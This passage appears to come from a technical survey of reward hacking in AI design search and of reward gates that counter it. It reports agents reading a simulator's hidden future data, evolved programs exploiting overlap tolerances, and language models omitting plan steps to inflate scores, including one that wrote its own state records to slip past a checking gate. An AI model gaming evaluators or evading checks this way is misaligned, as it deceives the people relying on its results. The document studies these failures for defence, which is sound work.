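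Some evaluators deliberately permit small errors. In one popular problem, a program packs 26 circles into a unit square and tries to maximise the sum of their radii. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, while two similar open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, have tolerances of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, every radius can grow by half that amount, which adds $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ to the score without improving the packing. EinsteinArena's agents took the record for a similar problem, 21 circles in a rectangle, with a much smaller improvement of about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. ShinkaEvolve reports its result both with and without the tolerance, and ThetaEvolve shrinks the circles afterwards to get a strictly valid packing.

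An agent exploited a different kind of gap during the development of *RoboPhD* (2026), a system that evolves agents and code. One benchmark task depends on the changing availability of "spot" computers, which are cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back. The agent found the whole record of future availability in the simulator's internal state and used it to plan, scoring far better than any legitimate solution. The resulting scheduler would be useless outside the simulator, where future availability is unknown. The developers redesigned the interface to hide the simulator's internals.

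### Older cases from simulated evolution

These exploits predate language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts how Karl Sims's virtual creatures exploited his physics engine. His swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast. The engine used Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant within each time step, so fast movements produced errors that built up into propulsion with no physical source. Other creatures knocked two corners of their bodies together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air.

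In later work by Nick Cheney and others, the number of cells in a soft robot affected the accuracy of its simulation. The simulator saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a handful of cells, which made the steps so long that the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator then pushed them out with enough force to send the robots drifting across the floor. Fixing this required more damping on contact with the ground, a minimum body size and a new rule for the time step.

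William Punch and a group of physicists were looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, but their search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model to forbid this. The next search found arrangements that scored very well but violated another physical law, and the physicists gave up on the project.

In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 more recent accounts from across machine learning. They conclude that large pretrained models have not solved the problem and can make it worse.

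### What the repair loop misses

Brenner and colleagues describe their method as a loop. ERA proposes designs and the simulator scores them. Antigravity and the human expert then look for designs that break the laws of physics, Antigravity patches the simulator or adds a constraint, and the search starts again. The loop lowered the scores from four times the flat panel's to a level that the available sunlight can support.

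However, it closes only the exploits that someone notices, and those in the solar study were obvious. The panels in the first design are visibly floating, and a stack of slivers is almost as easy to question. An error that added 3% to an ordinary-looking structure would go unnoticed. The best surviving design beats the open cube by 2.9%. Its shape makes sense, and the gain may well be real, but a margin that small needs to be checked with smaller cells, a second ray tracer or a physical model, and the paper reports none of these.

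After each patch to the simulator, a repeated search favours whatever errors remain. People tend to fix the large, obvious errors first, so exploits in later rounds are the hardest to tell from good designs. A round with no suspicious designs therefore does not show that the simulator is sound.

Some developers have tried to detect such exploits automatically. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) presents Vesper, a system in which a second agent reads the code of every candidate that passes evaluation and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars flagged candidates from serving as parents, so a single candidate with an inflated score cannot take over the population. This should work well against a program that hard-codes the expected answers. It looks less promising against the very thin solar panels, because the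 code that produces them looks like ordinary geometry code. The second agent would have to know, or guess, that the ray tracer fails at small gaps.

Another approach is to check the winning design independently of the evaluator that guided the search. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) uses a checker that shares no code with the solver, allows no overlap and recalculates the sum of the radii. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) uses ordinary arithmetic during the search, then converts the final solution to fractions and recalculates everything exactly. The program replaces logarithms that have no exact value with fractions, rounded in the direction that cannot make the result look better than it is. Exact arithmetic is slow, and AlphaEvolve's users weighed the same trade-off on another problem, between a fast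 verifier that let errors through and a slower one they could trust. Only a few finalists need the slow check, so the extra computing time stays manageable, but if the search evaluator lets errors through, the search may still be wasted on designs that fail the final check.

Engineering simulators rarely have an exact version to check a design against. The nearest equivalent is to rerun the winning design on a finer grid or in an independently written simulator. That would probably expose a numerical error, since two programs seldom fail at the same gap between panels, but it would not catch a design that exploits physics both programs leave out. A second ray tracer would probably have caught the slivers, but like the first, it would have accepted panels hanging in mid-air.

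## Plans that score higher by leaving out necessary steps

The floating solar panels scored well partly because the simulator omitted the cost of supports. Similarly, a model that predicts a plan's outcome usually counts only the costs and risks of the steps in the plan, so an agent can raise the score by listing fewer steps.

*Win by Silence* (Manchuliantsau, 2026) studied this effect in business plans that a language model wrote for start-ups. Instead of a physical simulator, the study used a staged expected-value model, a standard way to value a project that can fail at several points. It calculates what the plan is worth on average if the company pays for each step in turn and stops at the first failure. Nobody can check this value when it is calculated, because the real outcome comes years later and may never become public.

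### How the model scores a plan

A plan is a chain of $n$ steps, numbered from 0 to $n-1$, and each step takes the company from one state to the next. Step $i$ costs $c_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$. Reaching the final state is worth $V$. The model works backwards from the end:

$$R_n = V, \qquad R_i = -c_i + p_i R_{i+1}.$$

$R_i$ is the expected value of the plan from step $i$ onwards, so $R_0$ is the score of the whole plan.

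The language model that writes the plan cannot enter these numbers. In *From Checker to Forecaster* (Manchuliantsau, 2026), a program starts from a fixed probability for each type of step, adjusts it for the available evidence, and sets a minimum cost. It calculates $V$ by multiplying the size of the market by estimates of how much the company could capture and defend. But the language model can still exploit the score by choosing which steps the plan contains.

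Take an invented plan for a medical-device company, with a final value of 20 and all amounts in millions of dollars:

| Step | Probability | Cost | Value from this step onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Build a prototype | 0.8 | 1 | −1 + 0.8 × 3.5 = 1.8 |
| 1. Get regulatory approval | 0.5 | 2 | −2 + 0.5 × 11 = 3.5 |
| 2. Sell to hospitals | 0.6 | 1 | −1 + 0.6 × 20 = 11 |

The plan scores 1.8. Suppose the agent deletes step 1 and edits step 0 so that it ends with an approved device, leaving step 0's cost and probability unchanged. The score more than quadruples to −1 + 0.8 × 11 = 7.8, although the company now plans to sell a device that no regulator has approved.

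### The gain from deleting a step

After the deletion of step $k$, the step before it leads straight to $R_{k+1}$ instead of $R_k$. Since $R_k$ is $p_k R_{k+1}$ minus the cost $c_k$, the value at that point changes by

$$R_{k+1} - R_k = (1-p_k)R_{k+1} + c_k.$$

The company gets that far only if every earlier step succeeds, so the change in the score is

$$\Delta_k = \Big(\prod_{i<k} p_i\Big)\big[c_k + (1-p_k)R_{k+1}\big].$$

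In the example, omitting the approval step raises the plan's score by 0.8 × (2 + 0.5 × 11) = 6. Of this, 1.6 comes from not paying for approval and 4.4 from leaving out the risk that the regulator refuses it.

Deleting a step can also lower the score. If $p_k$ is below 1 and the earlier steps can succeed, the score rises only when

$$R_{k+1} > -\frac{c_k}{1-p_k}.$$

If selling to hospitals cost 20 instead of 1, the value from that step onwards would be −8, below the threshold of −4. Deleting the approval step would then lower the score from −5.8 to −7.4, because a refusal from the regulator would have spared the company a bigger loss later. A more realistic model would let the company choose to stop before a step that is likely to lose money. No value could then fall below zero, so deleting a step could never lower the score, and the more realistic model would be easier to exploit.

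Shortening a plan is often legitimate. In classical planning, every action has listed preconditions and effects, so a program can check whether a shortened plan still works. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, study how to cut a plan to fit a smaller budget, for example when spacecraft operators would rather skip some tasks than upload an unverified sequence of commands. The shorter plan may drop less valuable goals, but every remaining action must still be possible. A planner with this rule would reject the shortened medical-device plan, because selling requires approval and no remaining step provides it. The staged-value model has no such rule and gives a high score $S$ to a plan outside the executable set $E$, as the simulator did with design C in the earlier example.

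### Tests on 26 plans

Manchuliantsau used 26 plans that a language model had reconstructed from early descriptions of companies in the 2012–2014 classes of Y Combinator, a start-up programme. The first and last steps of each plan had to stay, which left 57 possible deletions. The formula correctly predicted the change in score for all 57. The score rose in 27 cases and fell in 30, but every plan had at least one deletion that raised it. Deleting the last removable step always raised the score, presumably because most of the costs come before that step and the final value comes after it.

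This was surprising because five of the plans had seemed resistant in an earlier test. In that test, the program recalculated the costs and probabilities after each deletion, which sometimes turned a gain into a loss or the reverse. Even so, the shortened plan scored at least as high as the original in 21 of 26 cases. The count was the same whether Manchuliantsau deleted the most expensive removable step or a random one.

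The next experiment tested whether an agent would find the flaw without help. A language model received each plan and was asked to raise its score while keeping the final goal. The prompt said it could restructure, merge, add or remove steps, but did not mention that removing one could raise the score. The model had five revisions per plan and saw the score as feedback. For 21 of the 26 plans, it found a higher-scoring version with an uncovered change of state, meaning a change that the plan's listed work does not account for. It usually did so in the first or second revision. Only one plan improved without such a gap.

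A model that can remove steps and see the resulting score can find the flaw by trial and error. The count also depends on Manchuliantsau's own detector, which found changes not covered by the listed work in 53 of the 54 revisions that raised the score. A separate measure, which looks only for steps skipped from the original chain, found them in 9 of the 54. Some of the other 44 revisions flagged by the detector may contain merged or reworded steps that it could not match.

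### Asking a judge model

A second language model could check each plan for missing steps. Manchuliantsau showed a judge model the complete and shortened versions of each plan side by side. The judge rated the complete version as more complete in all 26 pairs, but when asked which plan was better, it chose the shortened one every time. Manchuliantsau attributes this to the judge also weighing costs and returns, which the omission improves. Manchuliantsau tested one judge model and asked it each question once, so other judges might do better.

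In practice, a judge usually sees only one version of a plan. When this judge read plans one at a time, it located the gap in 23 of the 26 shortened plans, but it also reported gaps in 25 of the 26 complete ones, so rejecting every plan it flagged would leave almost none.

Medical studies have found a similar weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues took accurate notes of medical consultations and introduced one error into each. Eight versions of a judge then compared the notes with transcripts. When the error was an added or altered fact, they rated the flawed note below the accurate one in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, used a structured evaluation that found such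 omissions in 551 responses. The main judge model rated 477 of those responses as having none.

Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The two methods that did this still caught only 25% and 37% of the flawed notes, and they wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the accurate ones.

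### Refusing to score an incomplete plan

Manchuliantsau also replaces the open question with a list, but a program does the checking. Each step has a record of the state before and after it. Every change between the two comes with obligations, which are conditions a program can test, such as whether a required field is present. If a plan includes a change without meeting its obligations, the gate withholds the score and returns a list of the unmet ones. In the medical-device example, the edited prototype step ends with an approved device but includes no work towards approval, so the gate would withhold the score and list the missing work.

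The gate refused all 26 shortened plans and accepted all 26 originals. Accepting the originals is less impressive than it looks, because the state records come from those plans, so each one is partly checked against itself.

Manchuliantsau repeated the optimisation experiment, this time giving the model the gate's decision and the list of unmet obligations along with the score. The model repaired the gap in its next revision after 47 of 54 refusals. The number of plans that scored higher with every change covered rose from 1 to 13 of 26. The gate therefore also changed which plans the model proposed. The two versions of the experiment together took 269 model calls and cost about $6.

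A plan that includes the necessary steps is not necessarily a better business plan. In Manchuliantsau's companion study, 21 of the 26 companies had clearly succeeded or failed, so their outcomes could be compared with the scores. The staged-value model showed no advantage over a simple rule of thumb in ranking them, and its ranking mostly reflected market size.

A milder rule, which still reported the score but removed the final value if the path to it contained a gap, worked less well. The shortened plan still scored at least as high as the original in 18 of 26 cases, compared with 21 before. In these cases both plans had negative scores, and the shortened plan's was closer to zero because it listed fewer costs.

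Another possible repair is to reward the quality of a plan's individual steps, but models can exploit this too. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models on rewards for correct reasoning steps. Under one formula, the models put the whole solution into a single step, which earned full marks if it was correct. Under others, they split simple operations into many small steps to raise the share of correct ones. *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* (2025) uses a training reward for laboratory protocols that combines gates with a comparison to the number of steps in a reference protocol. A new business plan has no such reference.

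Chip designers face the same incentive to omit things, because a circuit with fewer functions takes up less area. The benchmark in *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) therefore gives a score of zero to any circuit that fails a functional test, however small the circuit is. Bhadra points out that such a gate can reject only the faults its tests catch, and measures the tests by putting deliberate faults into correct circuits. In RTLLM v2.0, a widely used benchmark, the tests for 72% of the 46 circuits examined caught fewer than 95% of the faults, and the tests for three circuits caught none. A gate for plans can be checked in a similar way, with little effort, by deleting steps from complete plans and seeing whether the gate rejects them.

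### What a refusal should tell the agent

Manchuliantsau did not test a gate that refuses without giving reasons, so it is unclear how many of the 47 repairs depended on the list. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, made this comparison in small text-adventure games. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had four attempts to get it right. With only an error message, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 14 of 50 games. It solved 18 when the feedback also quoted the failed command and gave its exact location, and 36 when the feedback also listed the commands that would be valid at that point. Whether the feedback came as prose or as a structured record made almost no difference.

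Earlier studies found less benefit from detailed feedback. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model produced valid plans 40% of the time on its first attempt. The rate rose to 74% when a checker reported only whether each attempt was valid, and to 86% when it identified the first error. Listing every error brought no further gain. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that repeating the original question until a reliable checker accepted the answer worked about as well as giving feedback. But *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that feedback beat independent restarts, and contrasts this with the earlier results on deterministic tasks.

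Feedback may help most when it narrows down what the model should try next, which would reconcile these results. The gate's list does this partly, by naming the missing work but leaving the model to decide how to do it. The list cannot help with missing work that the gate does not detect.

If the rules of a domain are known, a program can make many of the repairs itself. *GAVEL* (2026) does this for robot plans. If a robot tries to grasp something out of reach, the program inserts a step that moves the robot closer. If the object is in a closed container, the program adds steps to go there and open it. It calls the language model for a new plan only when its rules contain no repair. Nobody has a comparable rulebook for start-ups, so the gate has to rely on state records derived from a language model's text.

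### How agents get around the gate

Even with feedback from the gate, the model produced higher-scoring versions with uncovered changes for 17 of the 26 plans. The gate presumably refused many of these. Ten cases are more worrying because the plan satisfied the gate's records but still skipped a step in the original chain.

Manchuliantsau then tested a more capable opponent, a language model that had information about how the gate worked and could write the state records along with the plan. It evaded the gate on all six plans tested, each time on its first revision. The records agreed with the plan because the model had written both. Requiring quotations from the source documents did not prevent this, because a genuine quotation can accompany a step that does none of the missing work.

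Minimum costs were more effective. They make the program charge for the size of the change between the two states, however little work the plan describes. With both the quotation rule and minimum costs in force, the number of evasive plans that outscored the honest version fell from six to three. The number that raised a negative score to zero or above, and so looked worth funding, fell from five to none. These numbers are small and come from a single scoring model, and Manchuliantsau is developing a commercial version of the system.

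Under the formula, minimum costs remove only part of the incentive to omit steps. Suppose the program adds the cost of approval to the edited prototype step in the medical-device plan, so that the step costs 3 instead of 1. The shortened plan then scores −3 + 0.8 × 11 = 5.8, still far above the honest plan's 1.8, because the model still leaves out the 50% risk of refusal. If the program also lowers the step's probability to 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the score falls to 1.4, and leaving out approval no longer raises the score. To do this for real plans, the program would need reliable figures, from a source other than the agent, for how often companies achieve each kind of change.

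## Making reward depend on executability

The gate for business plans withheld the whole score from incomplete plans, while the minimum costs only lowered a plan's score. Engineers who score designs with a simulator can similarly add a bonus for executability, subtract a penalty for violating a constraint, or withhold the score from any design that fails a gate. These options differ in how much higher an invalid design must score in the simulator to beat a valid one.

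### Three formulas

Let $S(x)$ be the simulated score, as before. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if the design passes the executability check and 0 if it fails, and let $v(x)$ measure how far the design violates the constraint, with $v = 0$ for a valid design. The three rewards are

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = S + b\,e, \qquad R_{\text{penalty}} = S - w\,v, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = e\,S,$$

where $b$ is the size of the bonus and $w$ is the weight of the penalty. The table applies them to the four designs from the earlier example, with a bonus of 50, a weight of 1,000 and a violation of 0.1 for design C.

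| Design | Simulated score | With bonus | With penalty | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 110 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 125 | 75 | 75 |
| C (nobody can build it) | 300 | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| D | 90 | 140 | 90 | 90 |

C still wins with the bonus and with the penalty. With the gate, D wins, as it did when an executability check removed C.

With a bonus of $b$ for valid designs, an invalid design still earns the highest reward if it scores more than $b$ above the best valid one. C scores 210 points more than D, so any bonus below 210 leaves C with the higher reward. The engineer can't work out the required bonus in advance, because it depends on an invalid design that the agent hasn't found yet.

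Scores with a fixed range are an exception. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a bonus slightly above 1 ranks every valid design above every invalid one. But designs that run and do nothing else also get the bonus, so a degenerate design with a simulated score of 0 gets about half of the maximum reward, whereas a gate would give it no reward.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of guidance for AlphaEvolve users, describes a related problem with weighted sums. AlphaEvolve may concentrate on one sub-score that is easy to raise and ignore the others. Google suggests lowering that sub-score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right. But if the easy sub-score is executability, lowering its weight also lets an invalid design outscore a valid one with a smaller lead on the other sub-scores.

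### The most profitable violation

A penalty grows with the violation, so small violations are cheap. Suppose that a bracket scores 75 with the thinnest wall the workshop can make. If the wall is thinner than that by a fraction $v$, the simulated score rises by $300\sqrt{v}$ and the penalty takes away $1000v$. The agent's net gain is

$$g(v) = 300\sqrt{v} - 1000v, \qquad g'(v) = \frac{150}{\sqrt{v}} - 1000.$$

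The derivative is zero at $\sqrt{v} = 0.15$, so the score is highest at a violation of $v = 0.0225$. This violation adds 45 points and loses 22.5, for a net gain of 22.5. The highest-scoring bracket therefore has a wall 2.25% too thin and a score of 97.5, and the workshop cannot make it. Any violation smaller than 0.09 raises the agent's score.

A larger weight shrinks the problem, so a heavy penalty can be good enough in practice. With a weight of $w$, the most profitable violation in this example is $(150/w)^2$ and the profit is $22{,}500/w$. With a weight of 10,000, the profit falls to 2.25 points, and a wall that should be 1 mm thick is too thin by about 0.2 micrometres, which hardly any workshop would notice.

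However, the net gain from exceeding the limit never reaches zero, because the square root is infinitely steep at $v = 0$. If the score rose linearly, say by $300v$, any penalty weight above 300 would remove the incentive. The right weight therefore depends on how steeply the score rises just past the limit, and engineers rarely know that before the search starts.

The same guidance from Google Cloud lists ignored penalties as a separate risk. When the objective is a score minus a weighted penalty, AlphaEvolve may score higher by ignoring the constraint. The guidance recommends first increasing the weight substantially and, if that fails, adding a sentence to the problem description saying that solutions which violate the constraint are "invalid regardless of score".

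The second remedy is probably weaker than it sounds. The sentence may influence which programs the language model writes, but the evaluator still gives a violating program the higher score, so the search is still more likely to select it as a parent for the next generation. Writing the same rule into the evaluator would reject violating programs instead of only penalising them. The guidance recommends this approach for another problem, saying that the evaluator should return no score when a program uses certain forbidden functions.

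Penalties make more sense for the constraints that Le Digabel and Wild call relaxable. A power plant that costs 2% more than the budget may still be worth building, and a penalty can reflect how much the extra cost matters. But a design for a bracket that nobody can make shouldn't get most of the reward that a manufacturable one would.

### What a gate changes

With a gate, Design C would get zero reward whether its simulated score was 300 or 3 million, so the size of its lead wouldn't matter. The engineer also has no weight to tune.

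Giving invalid designs a score of zero works only if zero is a bad score. In the medical-device example, the honest plan scored −5.8 when selling to hospitals was expensive, so an agent that got zero for an invalid plan would do better to submit one. For quantities such as drag or cost, where lower is better, zero could be the best possible score. A search can avoid this problem by discarding invalid designs without scoring them. Reinforcement learning usually assigns every answer a score, so an invalid design has to score worse than any valid design can.

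*ComfyUI-R1* (Xu, Wang et al., 2025) penalizes failures for a similar reason. Its model writes workflows for ComfyUI, a program in which users generate images by connecting processing steps. A workflow gets a negative reward if its format is wrong, its steps do not form a valid graph, or it includes a step that does not exist. Otherwise, it gets a positive reward that depends on whether it contains the right steps.

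Most gates also need some tolerance, since computers round numbers. This brings back a smaller version of the penalty problem. Suppose the gate accepts walls that are too thin by up to a fraction $\tau$. The gate doesn't penalize violations within the tolerance, so the agent uses all of it and gains $300\sqrt{\tau}$. With a tolerance of 0.01%, the agent gains 3 points, compared with 22.5 under the original penalty.

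An agent can gain more reward by exploiting a loose gate than by exploiting a penalty. With a tolerance of 1%, the agent gains 30 points from the gate, and the gains from the gate and the penalty are equal at a tolerance of about 0.56%. The engineer can make the tolerance harmless by setting the limit slightly stricter than the true one. If the thinnest wall that can be made is 1.00 mm and the tolerance is 1%, a limit of 1.02 mm ensures that even a design at the edge of the tolerance has a wall of about 1.01 mm. Shrinking the circles after the search, as ThetaEvolve does, serves the same purpose.

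The main drawback of a gate is that it treats all failures alike. A design with a wall 2% too thin and a program that doesn't parse both get zero, so the agent can't tell from the reward that the first is nearly right. Staged rewards, which give partial credit for passing early checks, are one way to address this.

### Gates for machines and CAD programs

BesiegeField uses the simplest form of gate:

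$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{valid}] \times P.$$

In the driving task, a machine is valid if it passes the parsing and overlap checks, and $P$ is the distance that its first block travels. In the throwing task, a valid machine must also meet the 3-metre height rule, so a catapult that throws the boulder far but too low gets zero reward, just like a program that refers to a missing block. The height rule goes beyond executability because it tests what the machine does.

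For a valid machine, the reward is whatever number the physics engine produces. Zhang and colleagues mention some odd-looking machines that score highly by exploiting the simulated physics, and the gate has no effect on those.

A gate also doesn't guarantee that the model makes fewer invalid designs. In the driving task, 46 of 50 machines were valid before any training and 42 of 50 after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while the best score rose from 19.10 to 45.72. The drop of four machines could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the gate reduced the failure rate. An engineer who only wants the best machine may not mind, because a rejected program wastes little compute.

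The same kind of gate appears in systems that write CAD programs. Niu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intent to Execution*, present CAD-RL, which trains a model to turn a written description and an optional picture into a script for CadQuery, a CAD library for the programming language Python. They describe executability as one of three rewards, alongside geometric accuracy and a mark from GPT-4o. This sounds like a bonus, but their formula is a gate:

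$$R = R_{\text{exec}} \left(\lambda_{\text{geom}} R_{\text{geom}} + \lambda_{\text{eval}} R_{\text{eval}}\right).$$

$R_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the script runs without error and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{geom}}$ measures the overlap between the generated and reference shapes as the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. $R_{\text{eval}}$ is GPT-4o's judgement of how well the code matches the request, and the $\lambda$s are weights.

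The gate probably matters more for the third reward than for the second. A script that crashes usually produces no shape to compare, so it would get no geometry reward under any of the three formulas. But GPT-4o could read a broken script and give it a good mark because it is clear what the script was meant to do, and the gate removes that mark.

*CME-CAD* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a second system from the same group, which starts from engineering drawings. An answer must contain the reasoning followed by the code, and the code must run, before the answer earns any credit for overlapping with the reference shape or placing the coordinate system correctly.

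CME-CAD's training method weakens the effect of the gates by replacing GRPO's negative advantages with zero. Niu and colleagues made this change so that small errors would not discourage exploration. A script that crashes therefore becomes less probable only when training makes other scripts more probable.

These systems produce code that nearly always runs. For requests in everyday language, reinforcement learning raised the share of CAD-RL's scripts that ran from 94.7% to 99.6%, and the average overlap from 63.9% to 72.3%. But most of the improvement in executability came earlier, from fine-tuning on worked examples, since only 52.5% of scripts from the original model, Qwen2.5-VL, ran.

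None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gate. The CAD-RL experiment removes reinforcement learning as a whole, including the reward for geometry. The CME-CAD and BesiegeField experiments all keep the gate and change other things. The CME-CAD ones change how several expert models learn from each other, and the BesiegeField ones change the program format, the feedback, the search and the training setup.

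### SLIC and the dead amplifier

In *SLIC*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without some of their gates. SLIC is a 4-billion-parameter language model that adjusts amplifier circuits. The components and their connections are fixed, and the model changes dimensions such as the length and width of each transistor. At every turn it reads the circuit description, the targets and the latest simulation results, then proposes changes such as making one transistor 50% longer. It has eight turns to meet targets for gain (how much the circuit amplifies), power consumption, bandwidth (the range of frequencies it handles) and phase margin (a measure of stability).

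Each proposal goes through four basic checks. The text must follow the required format, the changes must apply to parameters the model may edit, the new dimensions must lie within the range set for the manufacturing process, and the simulation must finish with usable numbers. A proposal that fails gets a reward of −0.1.

A circuit can pass all four checks and still not amplify anything. This keeps its power consumption very low, so a reward that adds up separate scores can favour it.

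For example, one of SLIC's test tasks requires a gain of at least 61.7 dB, power of at most 425.7 microwatts, a bandwidth of at least 43.1 kHz, and a phase margin between 30° and 90°. The starting circuit amplifies and exceeds the bandwidth target, but its gain is only 25.0 dB, it uses about 34 times the maximum power, and its phase margin is outside the range. SLIC scores gain, power and bandwidth from 0 to 1 according to how close each is to its target, and scores phase margin as pass or fail. By these formulas, the starting circuit gets about 0.41 for gain, 0.03 for power, 1 for bandwidth and 0 for phase margin, an average of 0.36.

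Now suppose the model nearly switches the amplifier off, so that its gain is −10 dB and the signal comes out weaker than it went in. The circuit would get 1 for power. It could also get 1 for bandwidth, which measures how evenly a circuit treats different frequencies, regardless of how weak the output is. Its average would then be at least 0.5, which is higher than the working circuit's.

SLIC prevents this with two further gates. If the gain is not positive, the circuit gets no credit for power, bandwidth or phase margin. If the circuit exaggerates some frequencies within its working range by more than 6 dB, it gets no credit for gain, bandwidth or phase margin, but it keeps the credit for power because the simulator measures power separately from the frequency response.

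These gates differ from the four basic checks because a dead amplifier could still be manufactured. Such an amplifier is a degenerate design, as the term is used here, and the gain gate checks that a design is at least minimally useful.

The complete reward for a turn is

$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if there is no usable measurement,} \\ 1 + 0.5\,\bar z & \text{if the circuit meets all four targets,} \\ 10^{(\Gamma - \Gamma^*)/20} & \text{if the gain } \Gamma \text{ is negative,} \\ \min(1-\epsilon,\ \bar r) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

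Here $\Gamma^*$ is the target gain in decibels, $\bar r$ is the average of the four scores after the gates, $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, and $\bar z$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the margin by which the circuit beats its targets. The dead amplifier in the example now gets a reward of about 0.0003. An amplifier with slightly more gain gets a slightly higher reward, so the reward still encourages amplification.

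An unsuccessful circuit always scores below 1, and a successful one scores between 1 and 1.5. The model therefore can't make up for missing one target by doing very well on another.

The extra half point lets the model keep learning when every circuit in a group succeeds, because their GRPO advantages would all be zero if they all scored 1. In a separate comparison, adding this bonus raised the success rate on known circuit types from 76.4% to 84.9%. It is safer than a bonus for executability because only circuits that meet every target receive it.

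### SLIC's tolerance

SLIC counts a target as met if the circuit comes within 5% of it, which gives the agent a small incentive to miss. A 5% change in power and a 5% change in bandwidth count equally toward the bonus. If a circuit is exactly on target for both, the agent can therefore earn more reward by letting it go 5% over its power budget, as long as this adds more than 5% to its bandwidth.

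The tolerance still seems worthwhile. When Xu and colleagues trained a version without it, the success rate on known circuit types fell from 87.1% to 81.7% in the usual test. The version trained with the tolerance also did better when the test required the exact targets. The researchers suggest that the looser threshold makes high rewards easier to reach early in training, while the bonus encourages the model to go past the target.

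This result concerns performance targets, which can be relaxed because an amplifier that is 3% over its power budget still amplifies. SLIC allows no tolerance on the permitted transistor dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show that a looser limit on dimensions would be wise.

### How much SLIC's gates contribute

In the main test, SLIC met all four targets within eight turns in 87.1% of attempts. The test had 840 tasks covering the 35 circuit types SLIC had seen in training. The original model, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded in 2.3% of attempts, and fine-tuning it on examples from the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash raised its success rate to 26.5%. DeepSeek itself succeeded in 38.6%. GPT-6 Astra did better than SLIC after eight turns (90.6%) but worse after four (67.1% against 74.9%).

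These figures reflect the whole training method. To isolate the two amplifier gates, Xu and colleagues trained the same model without them and tested both versions under the same definition of success:

| Test | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Known circuit types, 4 turns | 74.9% | 68.6% |
| Known circuit types, 8 turns | 87.1% | 82.8% |
| New circuit types, 4 turns | 56.8% | 47.2% |
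| New circuit types, 8 turns | 70.6% | 63.6% |
| Known types, harder targets, 8 turns | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| New types, harder targets, 8 turns | 53.9% | 49.2% |

The gates helped in every row, though the gain for known types with harder targets is small enough to be noise. On the standard eight-turn tests, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 2.4 to 6.2 percentage points on known types and 3.1 to 11.0 on new ones. These intervals account for variation between tasks but not between training runs, so retraining the two models could produce a different gain.

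The 82.8% success rate without gates is perhaps the more surprising result. If the model were strongly drawn to dead circuits, it might have been expected to do much worse without gates. The rest of the reward probably explains why it didn't. A dead circuit misses its gain target, so as long as the cap on unsuccessful scores stays in place, it can outscore a working near miss but never a success. The experiment also kept the four basic checks, so it measures the benefit of steering the model away from dead circuits during training and gives little evidence of what would happen if the simulator's raw numbers were the only reward. The success rates also don't show how often the ungated model settled on a dead circuit.

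A stricter gate gave the model credit for the easier targets only once its gain was within 5% of the target. When Xu and colleagues trained and tested on the harder tasks, this gate raised success from 58.0% to 63.5% on known types and from 50.3% to 56.5% on new ones. It made no clear difference on the standard tasks, where gain less often limited success.

The validity check had almost no effect when used to choose which proposal to continue from. During training, SLIC samples eight proposals at each turn and continues from one of them, normally a valid one. When Xu and colleagues let it continue from invalid proposals too, success on known types fell only from 77.5% to 76.9%. This variant favoured proposals with higher rewards, so it probably seldom chose an invalid one.

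### Failures in the group average

The reward for a failed design also affects how GRPO compares the valid ones. Suppose that four of eight circuits fail and get −0.1, while the others score 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Most of the standard deviation of 0.44 comes from the gap between failures and successes. The best valid circuit gets an advantage of +1.17 and the worst gets +0.83, so training reinforces them by similar amounts.

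SLIC avoids this by calculating two advantages and adding them. The first compares valid with invalid proposals, and in this example it is +1 for valid ones and −1 for invalid ones. The second compares only the circuits with usable measurements, and ranges from −1.34 to +1.34. The totals are +2.34 for the best valid circuit, −0.34 for the worst and −1 for each failure, so training clearly favors the best circuit and still ranks failures last.

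In a comparison where training continued after the first success, this change raised the success rate on known types from 79.0% to 85.2%. On new types it rose from 60.4% to 65.3%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The method needs at least two measured circuits with different scores before it can rank them. If all eight proposals fail, both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

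## Partial credit when most designs fail

How often a whole group fails depends on how many designs pass the gate. If each design passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of eight contains both passes and failures with probability

$$P(\text{both}) = 1 - (1-p)^8 - p^8.$$

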